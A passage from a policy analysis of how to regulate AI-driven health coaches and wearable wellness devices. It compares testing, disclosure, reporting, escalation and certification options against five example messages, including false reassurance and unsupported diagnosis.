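4. Take the screen away and ask what the participant believes. For Message B, a good question is "Could a cuff have shown 150 at that moment?" For Message E, it is "Do normal readings mean that the headaches have no serious cause?"
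5. Ask what the participant would do next, with options that include nothing, a cuff reading, an appointment, emergency care and a change of medication.

The company should decide on the correct answers and the main outcome before it collects any data. The mild stories in step 2 show whether a disclosure makes everyone choose to go to hospital, even when the problem is mild. Without those stories, such a disclosure would appear very successful.

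People don't always do what they intend, and they stop noticing a line they see every morning. The company can therefore follow up on Message B with a trial among real users, comparing only the versions it considers safe. It could count how many users record a cuff reading within a week, then ask the belief questions again after a month.

The number of participants depends on the improvement the company wants to detect. Suppose 50% of people understand the standard version correctly, and the company hopes that the specific one will raise this to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number needed in each group is

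n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)²

The first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.49 and the divisor is 0.01, so n is about 385 per group, or 770 people for two versions. If 20% of participants drop out, the company has to recruit about 482 per group.

| Aim | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Detect 50% to 60%, with 80% power | 385 |
| Detect 50% to 60%, with 90% power | 515 |
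| Detect 50% to 60% in three versions, each compared with the same control | 513 |
| Detect 50% to 55%, with 80% power | 1,562 |

The third row uses a stricter significance level because making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will appear to succeed by chance. All four groups together would need 2,052 people. These figures are numbers of people, so asking each person ten questions doesn't reduce them. A company that wants a separate result for users over 60 also needs the full number of people from that age group.

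An improvement from 50% to 60% would still leave four in ten people misunderstanding the message. The FDA's 2010 guidance on testing nonprescription drug labels suggests a better standard, which is to set a target for correct understanding in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could cause. The target should be high, perhaps 90%, for understanding that normal readings don't rule out a serious cause of headaches. If no version reaches it, the company should stop sending the message.

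## Choosing among proposed new duties

No law requires a wellness company to test its disclosures or to withdraw a message that most readers misunderstand. A legislator who wants to change that has to decide what should trigger a new duty. The trigger is now usually the maker's stated purpose. The alternative is to make interpretation the trigger, so that a company could freely show users their heart rate but would take on obligations once its software interpreted the reading. Karow already sees American practice beginning to distinguish collecting users' data from interpreting it.

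Two August 2026 papers in JAMA disagree about how much regulation these products need. *The Need to Avoid a Regulatory Gray Zone in Digital Wellness* (Whyte, 2026) calls for evidence standards proportionate to a product's possible benefits and harms. Curfman (also covered by Craven) would wait until the public clearly needs stricter rules. Waiting would be more reasonable if someone were collecting the evidence that could show that need.

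### Reasons for a separate duty

An interpretation can be wrong even when every reading behind it is accurate, as in Message E. Testing the sensor would not reveal this mistake, so stricter sensor rules would not prevent it.

Supporters of a duty can also argue that people act on advice more than on numbers. This is plausible, since many users don't understand their data and an interpretation includes a conclusion, but there is little evidence for it. In the small trial of the exercise app Bloom, users who got AI-written advice became no more active than users who didn't. A better experiment would show people the same reading with or without a sentence of interpretation, then compare how many sought care.

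Mistaken reassurance may also last longer than a mistaken alarm. Jessilyn Dunn of Duke University, who co-wrote the paper by Sullivan and colleagues, says anecdotal evidence suggests that people often check abnormal readings with an FDA-cleared device but may accept normal ones (quoted in Martinez, 2026, *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?*).

Generated text varies, so a single check before release covers only part of what people will read. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, told Congress in 2026 that without mandatory reporting, problems that emerge after release are hard to find before they injure someone.

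Companies also have a financial reason to bias their advice. *Meet the New Health Care Gatekeeper* (Karow, 2026) describes platforms that store a user's daily readings, interpret them with AI and direct the user to a clinical programme that the same company bills for. American law limits how doctors can profit from their own referrals, but legislators did not write those rules for wearable devices.

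### Reasons against one

A duty to test AI-generated text could be expensive for small companies. Suppose a clinician takes three minutes to grade a reply and charges $150 an hour. Grading 3,000 replies then takes 150 hours and costs $22,500. A company that changes its model every month and retests each time would spend $270,000 a year, not counting a second clinician to check the grades. Google could easily afford this, but a start-up might drop the feature. *Testimony of René Quashie* (2026) states that small businesses and start-ups make up 80% of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body with more than 1,200 members. A legislator could scale the testing duty to the number of users.

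Companies may also respond to a duty by telling users less. During the pandemic, Oura found that its model could detect COVID-19 2.75 days earlier than a test, its chief medical officer, Ricky Bloomfield, told MedTech Dive. Telling users "you may have COVID" would have required a full FDA submission, which Bloomfield thought would take years. Oura instead released a wellness feature in 2024 that reports only "minor" or "major" signs of illness. Because the existing rules caused that loss of information, a lighter duty for naming a disease might lead companies to tell users more.

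A third objection is that people can get the same advice elsewhere. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes how companies keep general AI assistants outside device rules by disclaiming medical advice in their terms of service, while people use the assistants for diagnosis anyway. If a duty covered only smartwatch makers, users could paste their readings into a chatbot. This mainly supports a wider duty. Legislators could cover any software that connects to a person's sensor data and interprets it, including ChatGPT's health feature. That duty still wouldn't protect people who type a reading into an ordinary chat, but monitoring all such chats to catch these cases would be hard to justify.

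### Limits on regulating speech

In the United States, companies could challenge some of these duties under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. A company could argue that "Your readings fit stage 1 hypertension" is a statement about the user's own data, and that the government can't require approval before anyone makes it.

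Nobody has settled whether a language model's output is the company's speech. In 2025, the judge in the Character.AI case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it was.

The First Amendment risk depends heavily on the kind of duty. A ban on naming diseases is the most open to challenge because it forbids statements that may be true. In *Thompson v. Western States* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising certain pharmacy-made drugs, partly because the government had not shown that rules without a speech ban would fail. The FDA's wellness policy is milder because it lets a company name a disease if the company accepts device regulation, but companies could challenge it on similar grounds.

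Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have given the government more room to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. In *NIFLA*, the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. A duty to publish an error range or list the warning signs of a stroke therefore has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Duties to test a product and report injuries are even more likely to survive, because they mostly regulate what the company does.

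### Where the duty should start

A duty on every interpretation would cover Message A, which is hard to justify for advice about bedtime. Whyte's version has this problem. As Henry summarizes it, Whyte expects more evidence for products that generate "individualized physiological insights", provide algorithmic assessments or influence decisions about using health care. Message A meets the first two criteria because it is an individualized insight from an algorithm. Only the third criterion, influence on health care decisions, separates it from Message E.

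A narrower duty could apply when software uses a person's readings to do any of the following:

- give a value or category that doctors use to diagnose disease
- state or imply that the person has, or does not have, a disease
- answer a question about a symptom

Message B gives a clinical value, Message D names a disease, and Message E answers a question about a symptom. Message A does none of these. A company couldn't avoid the duty by deleting "Take it easy today" and leaving "134/86" on the screen. That is sensible, because a cuffless blood pressure figure is already an interpretation of a pulse wave.

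### Keeping the present rules, or writing them into law

Curfman comes closest to defending the present arrangement. That arrangement needs no new legislation and leaves enforcement to the FDA, the FTC, state attorneys general and injured users. It rightly places no burden on Message A, requires only "validated" values for Message B, and lets Messages D and E reach users until someone investigates.

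The main argument for this option is that the FDA can tighten its policy if harm appears, but the policy waives the reports that would reveal the harm. The boundary is also vague because "low-risk" is open to interpretation, as David Cutler, a doctor quoted in *Why the FDA’s new digital health guidance has physicians on edge* (Pratt, 2026), points out.

Some in Congress want to make the lighter approach permanent. The *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representative Troy Balderson dated 7 April 2026, would remove general wellness products, including hardware, from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a product would have to be non-invasive, not implanted, intended for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease. Estimating a bodily measurement, showing trends or putting them in the context of sleep and stress would not by itself disqualify it.

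Despite its title, the draft creates no category for screeners. A feature that looks for hypertension would remain a device because it is related to diagnosing a disease. The draft also does not require validation or reports of harm. The health department, which includes the FDA, would have 180 days to set criteria for sensor products. These "may include" risk, labelling and how widely people accept the health claims, and the department could choose to add validation.

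The draft could revive the WHOOP dispute because one clause preserves the FDA's power over any product that meets the ordinary definition of a device. The agency could still argue that a blood pressure estimate is for diagnosis.

The FDA can currently attach conditions when it agrees not to enforce the device rules against a wristband. If wristbands were no longer classed as devices, the agency would lose that power and could only decide whether a product fits the definition of a device. The change would also remove the main legal bar to oversight by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, although that agency has little experience with misleading text.

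The draft requires labelling, including "user-facing claims", to stay within the product's stated purpose. Message D would break this rule if a generated reply counts as such a claim, but the draft does not specify whether it does. It is also unclear what the FDA could do about a violation, since its powers over misleading device labels apply only to products that legally count as devices.

Quashie told a House subcommittee on 15 April that the draft would codify the FDA's January policy and give developers certainty. He also asked Congress to explore separate pathways for functions that warn people of a risk without diagnosing them, which confirms that the draft doesn't provide one. ECRI asked the subcommittee for stronger safeguards. It also opposed a provision that would exempt more of the software that gives doctors a single recommendation, because doctors may trust the software too much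 if they can't see how it reached its answer. That provision wouldn't affect a consumer coach.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* that S. 3097, a Senate privacy bill, would protect data from wearables and health apps in much the way that the medical privacy law HIPAA protects patients' records. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by the software vendor Sahha, a Senate committee removed the bill's duty to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data. Better privacy would be welcome, but it would not ensure that messages such as B and E are correct.

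### Treating replies as evidence of purpose

Under this option, the FDA would judge a coach by what it usually tells people as well as by what its maker advertises. Kelshiker and colleagues argue for overseeing outputs, including how a company frames them and whether they could influence risky behaviour. Whyte likewise wants the FDA to consider what a product does in practice. The agency probably needs no new law, because its intended-use rule already covers a product's design. It could issue guidance on how many diagnostic replies, in what kind of sample, would change a coach's status.

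The sampling method would matter. When the FDA cited customers who used WHOOP's feature to monitor their hypertension, Karow objected that the agency gave no scale or frequency and didn't explain how it had collected the evidence. A random sample of replies would answer that criticism, which screenshots from angry customers can't do.

This option works best against Message D, since a coach that regularly diagnoses would lose its wellness status. It would also cover Message E if the FDA stated that dismissing a symptom counts as diagnosis. It does little about Message B, because the agency already accepts validated blood pressure figures as wellness outputs, and it doesn't affect Message A.

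The drawback is that there is no intermediate consequence. A coach found to be diagnosing would immediately become an unauthorized medical device, so officials might hesitate to act, and companies would have good reason not to read their own logs. The FDA could reduce this problem by promising not to use a company's own tests against it if the company fixes what it finds and publishes the results.

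In the EU, the coaches behind most versions of Messages B, D and E probably already count as medical devices. National authorities could sample a coach's replies now and use the results to question its stated purpose. The EU would have to amend the MDR's definition of intended purpose for generated replies to count automatically.

### A category between wellness and medical device

Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, proposed a category of "digital health screeners" in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025. Oura says these features could screen for conditions such as high blood pressure or sleep apnoea without the review that a full diagnostic tool requires. They would still have to meet accuracy and reliability standards.

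Under the proposal Bloomfield described to MedTech Dive, a company would mostly register the feature, as makers of the simplest devices do. It would also take on some duties from the next class up, including design controls, a quality management system, labelling rules and possibly monitoring after release. The company would validate its basic sensors, then run a large study to measure how many cases the feature catches and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. It would share the results with the FDA "for reference", without waiting for approval.

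Oura has an obvious interest in this, since it was preparing to submit a hypertension feature to the FDA. *‘Wellness’ feels like it’s losing all meaning in health tech*, a February 2026 column in The Verge, describes the company's lobbying in Washington, but the columnist concedes that Hale "has a point" about the two existing categories. Bloomfield's own example supports Hale, because "signs of a cardiovascular condition" would give a user far less to act on than "you may have high blood pressure". Oura's category could permit the clearer version of Message C that the current policy rules out.

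Bloomfield argues that a screener carries less risk because a doctor still has to confirm the result, but this applies only to people who get an alert. Apple's cleared feature misses 59% of people with hypertension, which leaves them with no alert for a doctor to check. The public knows that figure because Apple went through FDA review. Under Oura's plan, the FDA would receive companies' studies only for reference, so a separate rule would have to require companies to publish them.

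The proposal also fits the five messages poorly. Bloomfield would leave devices that show a blood pressure figure in the stricter class, although the FDA's January policy now allows such figures in wellness products. If both positions became law unchanged, a product showing Message B could be sold without registration, while one giving a plain warning about possible hypertension would need a quality system. Message D goes beyond screening and would need full review. Message E makes no screening claim, so it could stay in the wellness category. Message A would be unaffected.

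Academic proposals go further. Whyte suggests graduated evidence requirements, and Kelshiker and colleagues want patients, clinicians, data scientists and advocacy groups to help assess risk. Patients might well spot false reassurance that engineers overlook. But Kelshiker and colleagues don't explain who would decide when these groups disagree, and a company needs one answer before it launches a product.

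The FDA is trying something similar with its TEMPO pilot. Parks and Shick (2026), in *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation*, call it a "regulatory middle ground" because it requires a quality management system instead of immediate authorization. They argue that the burden of ordinary clearance drives many AI mental health products into the unregulated consumer market. FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant in July. Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reports that the real-world data will come through Medicare. People on Medicare are mostly over 65, so the data may show little about younger buyers of fitness bands.

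Bloomfield believes the FDA could make most of Oura's proposed changes without Congress, though he would prefer a statute. An earlier pilot suggests more caution about acting without one. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung, to test a system that assessed software makers instead of reviewing each product in full. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that a new approach like this would require legislation.

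Hearing aids are an encouraging precedent. Kelshiker and colleagues write that people who couldn't afford hearing aids were using consumer sound amplifiers instead. Congress ordered a category of over-the-counter hearing aids in 2017, and the FDA's rules followed in 2022. Adults can now buy these aids without a medical examination, but the makers must limit how loud the aids can get and list warning signs that call for a doctor. The same approach could suit a blood pressure notice. It is harder to apply to a coach, because a regulator can't limit false reassurance the way it limits volume.

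### Requiring published validation

Sullivan and colleagues want minimum validation standards for wellness devices that produce clinically relevant measurements. ECRI would require companies to test performance across demographic groups. Whyte would add a label showing whether the evidence for a product comes from customers' experience, observational data, performance studies or clinical trials.

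The FDA could do much of this by defining "validated" in its guidance and making publication of results a condition of enforcement discretion. It would then regulate products without published results as ordinary devices. Congress would have to extend these requirements to software that the 2016 exclusion places outside the FDA's authority, though that exclusion probably does not cover a software coach that assesses symptoms.

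A useful standard would have to specify the results as well as the sample. For Message B, the company should publish the range that contains 95% of its errors, with separate results for people whose blood pressure is high. For a notice, it should publish how many cases the feature misses. Suppose a regulator wants to know this share to within 5 percentage points, and expects it to be near 50%. The number of people with the condition that the study needs is

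n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²

which is about 384. If 30% of volunteers have undiagnosed hypertension, the company must recruit about 1,280 people. Apple analysed 1,863, so the demand is realistic for a large firm. Equally precise results for four demographic groups would need about 5,100 people if the condition were as common in each group. ECRI's requirement is worth having, but a regulator may have to accept wider margins for small groups or let companies pool their studies.

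Validating the sensor does not address Message E, so the company would also have to test how often its coach dismisses symptoms in a representative sample, publish the result, and repeat the test after each major change to the model. A similar test would measure how often the coach produces Message D. An ordinary sleep study should be enough for Message A, and a regulator could leave that study voluntary.

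### Requiring reports of harm

ECRI points to the lack of mandatory reporting, and Whyte proposes closer monitoring of widely used products. The FDA could restore the reporting duty for products that are legally devices, because it waived that duty through its own policy. Requiring reports for other software would take legislation or a different agency.

Reporting works well when users can see what injured them, but much less well for Message E. In one case where it worked, Fitbit recalled its Ionic watch in 2022 after more than 100 reports of overheating batteries, some of which had burned people, as Kelshiker and colleagues recount.

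Suppose a popular AI coach wrongly reassures 10,000 people with symptoms in a year, and the resulting delay in seeking care seriously harms 1% of them, or 100 people. If 2% of those harmed make the connection and complain, the company receives two complaints. These rates are invented, but they show how a regulator relying on complaints could underestimate a serious problem.

A better duty would cover events that the company can see. The company could review a random sample of conversations each month and report the share in which the AI gave an unsupported diagnosis or dismissed symptoms. It could also report conversations in which a user mentions a hospital visit after the AI had reassured them. Reviewers would read sensitive health data, so the company should remove names and limit access.

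This would detect Messages D and E fairly well. It would find an inaccurate Message B only when users also recorded cuff readings, and it should ignore Message A. The reports come after people have read the messages, but could stop the next version from repeating the mistake.

### Requiring the coach to send people to care

The twelve state laws on companion chatbots already impose a duty of this kind. They require a referral when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a legislature could require the same for chest pain, stroke symptoms and sudden severe headaches. State attorneys general could enforce the duty. At the federal level, the FDA would need to clarify that a product can make such referrals without losing its wellness status. It could do that through guidance, but a duty covering every coach would need a statute.

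Kelshiker and colleagues warn that the ban on states unduly restricting interstate commerce could limit state rules for wearables sold nationwide. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork from other states. Federal attempts to override state AI laws are probably a bigger threat to such rules.

The main drawback is unnecessary care. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartwatches for the Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmia*, a 2021 review, warns of overdiagnosis and extra work for doctors who lack guidance on how to handle alerts. Suppose 100,000 people ask a coach about headaches and 500 have a dangerous cause. A filter that catches 80% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would send 10,350 people to urgent care, of whom 400 need it and 9,950 don't, or about 25 unnecessary visits for each useful one.

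A legislator can avoid much of this by requiring conditional advice. Most users who read "Get emergency help if the headache is sudden and severe" can see that the warning doesn't apply to them. The coach should reserve direct instructions to seek help for users who report a recognized danger sign.

Referral is the cheapest effective remedy for Message E. For Message B, an alarming cuffless estimate should lead to a prompt cuff check rather than an emergency department visit, because the estimate may be 30 points off. Referral does not correct an unsupported diagnosis in Message D, and Message A does not need it. The law should also stop a company from using the warning to sell its own appointments, the conflict of interest Karow describes.

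### Relying on independent certification

Under certification, an outside organization tests the feature and lets the company display a mark. *Health app policy*, a 2022 comparison of nine countries, describes a Swedish plan in which the national accreditation agency would certify third parties to approve wellness apps. Sweden had extensive quality criteria based on an international standard, and one idea was to show a quality mark in app stores and on the national health portal.

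American industry prefers to write its own standards. Quashie says the Consumer Technology Association has formed a group on wearable performance and trust, which will recommend ways to show that devices work as intended. The association published its first health standard, on step counting, in 2016. Its engineers know the products well, but its members also sell them. A recommended method also does not by itself set a maximum permitted error.

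Voluntary certification needs no legislation, and the FTC could act against a company that misuses a certification mark. Large customers could give companies a reason to get certified by refusing to buy uncertified products. *Digital health tools and point solutions* notes that purchasers often have to judge whether such products work. A mark with strict standards would save each of them from repeating that work. A compulsory scheme would need a statute, and a government body would have to check the certifiers, who otherwise have an incentive to please the companies that pay them.

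To test a coach, an outside tester could keep a secret bank of questions and change it regularly, so a company couldn't tune its model to pass. This would help with Messages D and E, but only if the mark covers conversations as well as sensors. A blood pressure standard would catch a bad Message B. A company might pay a modest fee for Message A, unless the scheme leaves out sleep trends. As with the EU's label for wellness apps, buyers may assume a mark covers more than it does.

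### Which failures each option would catch

No single option covers all the failures, and several work better together. Regulators could reasonably start by requiring fixed safety text for symptom questions, because it is cheap and addresses the most dangerous message. They should then require companies to publish validation results, including the share of cases a feature misses and test results for the coach's replies. Monthly sampling would show whether those results still hold. A middle category could combine these duties and let companies name the condition they are warning about, but Oura's version would need to cover replies to symptoms as well as alerts.

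The FDA could begin by defining "validated", permitting emergency advice, and making sampling reports a condition of enforcement discretion. Balderson's draft would prevent the FDA from setting that condition for products it removes from the device definition.

In the table, "silent failure" means that a person has a problem but the feature never sends a notice, as can happen with Message C.

| Option | Wrong number (Message B) | Unsupported diagnosis (Message D) | False reassurance (Message E) | Silent failure | Burden on Message A |
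|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Sometimes, after a complaint | Sometimes, after a complaint | Rarely | No | None |
| Replies as evidence of purpose | No | Yes, if frequent | Yes, if dismissing a symptom counts as diagnosis | No | None |
| Oura's middle category | No | No, left to full device review | No | Only if makers must publish missed cases | None |
| Published validation | Yes | Yes, if it covers replies | Yes, if it covers replies | Yes, shows how many people it misses | None if voluntary for sleep |
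| Incident reporting | Rarely | Yes, with sampled conversations | Yes, with sampled conversations | No | None |
| Required escalation | Partly, by prompting a cuff check | No | Yes, for recognized danger signs | No | None |
| Independent certification | Yes, if it limits errors | Yes, if it covers replies | Yes, if it covers replies | Yes, if it limits missed cases | A possible fee |
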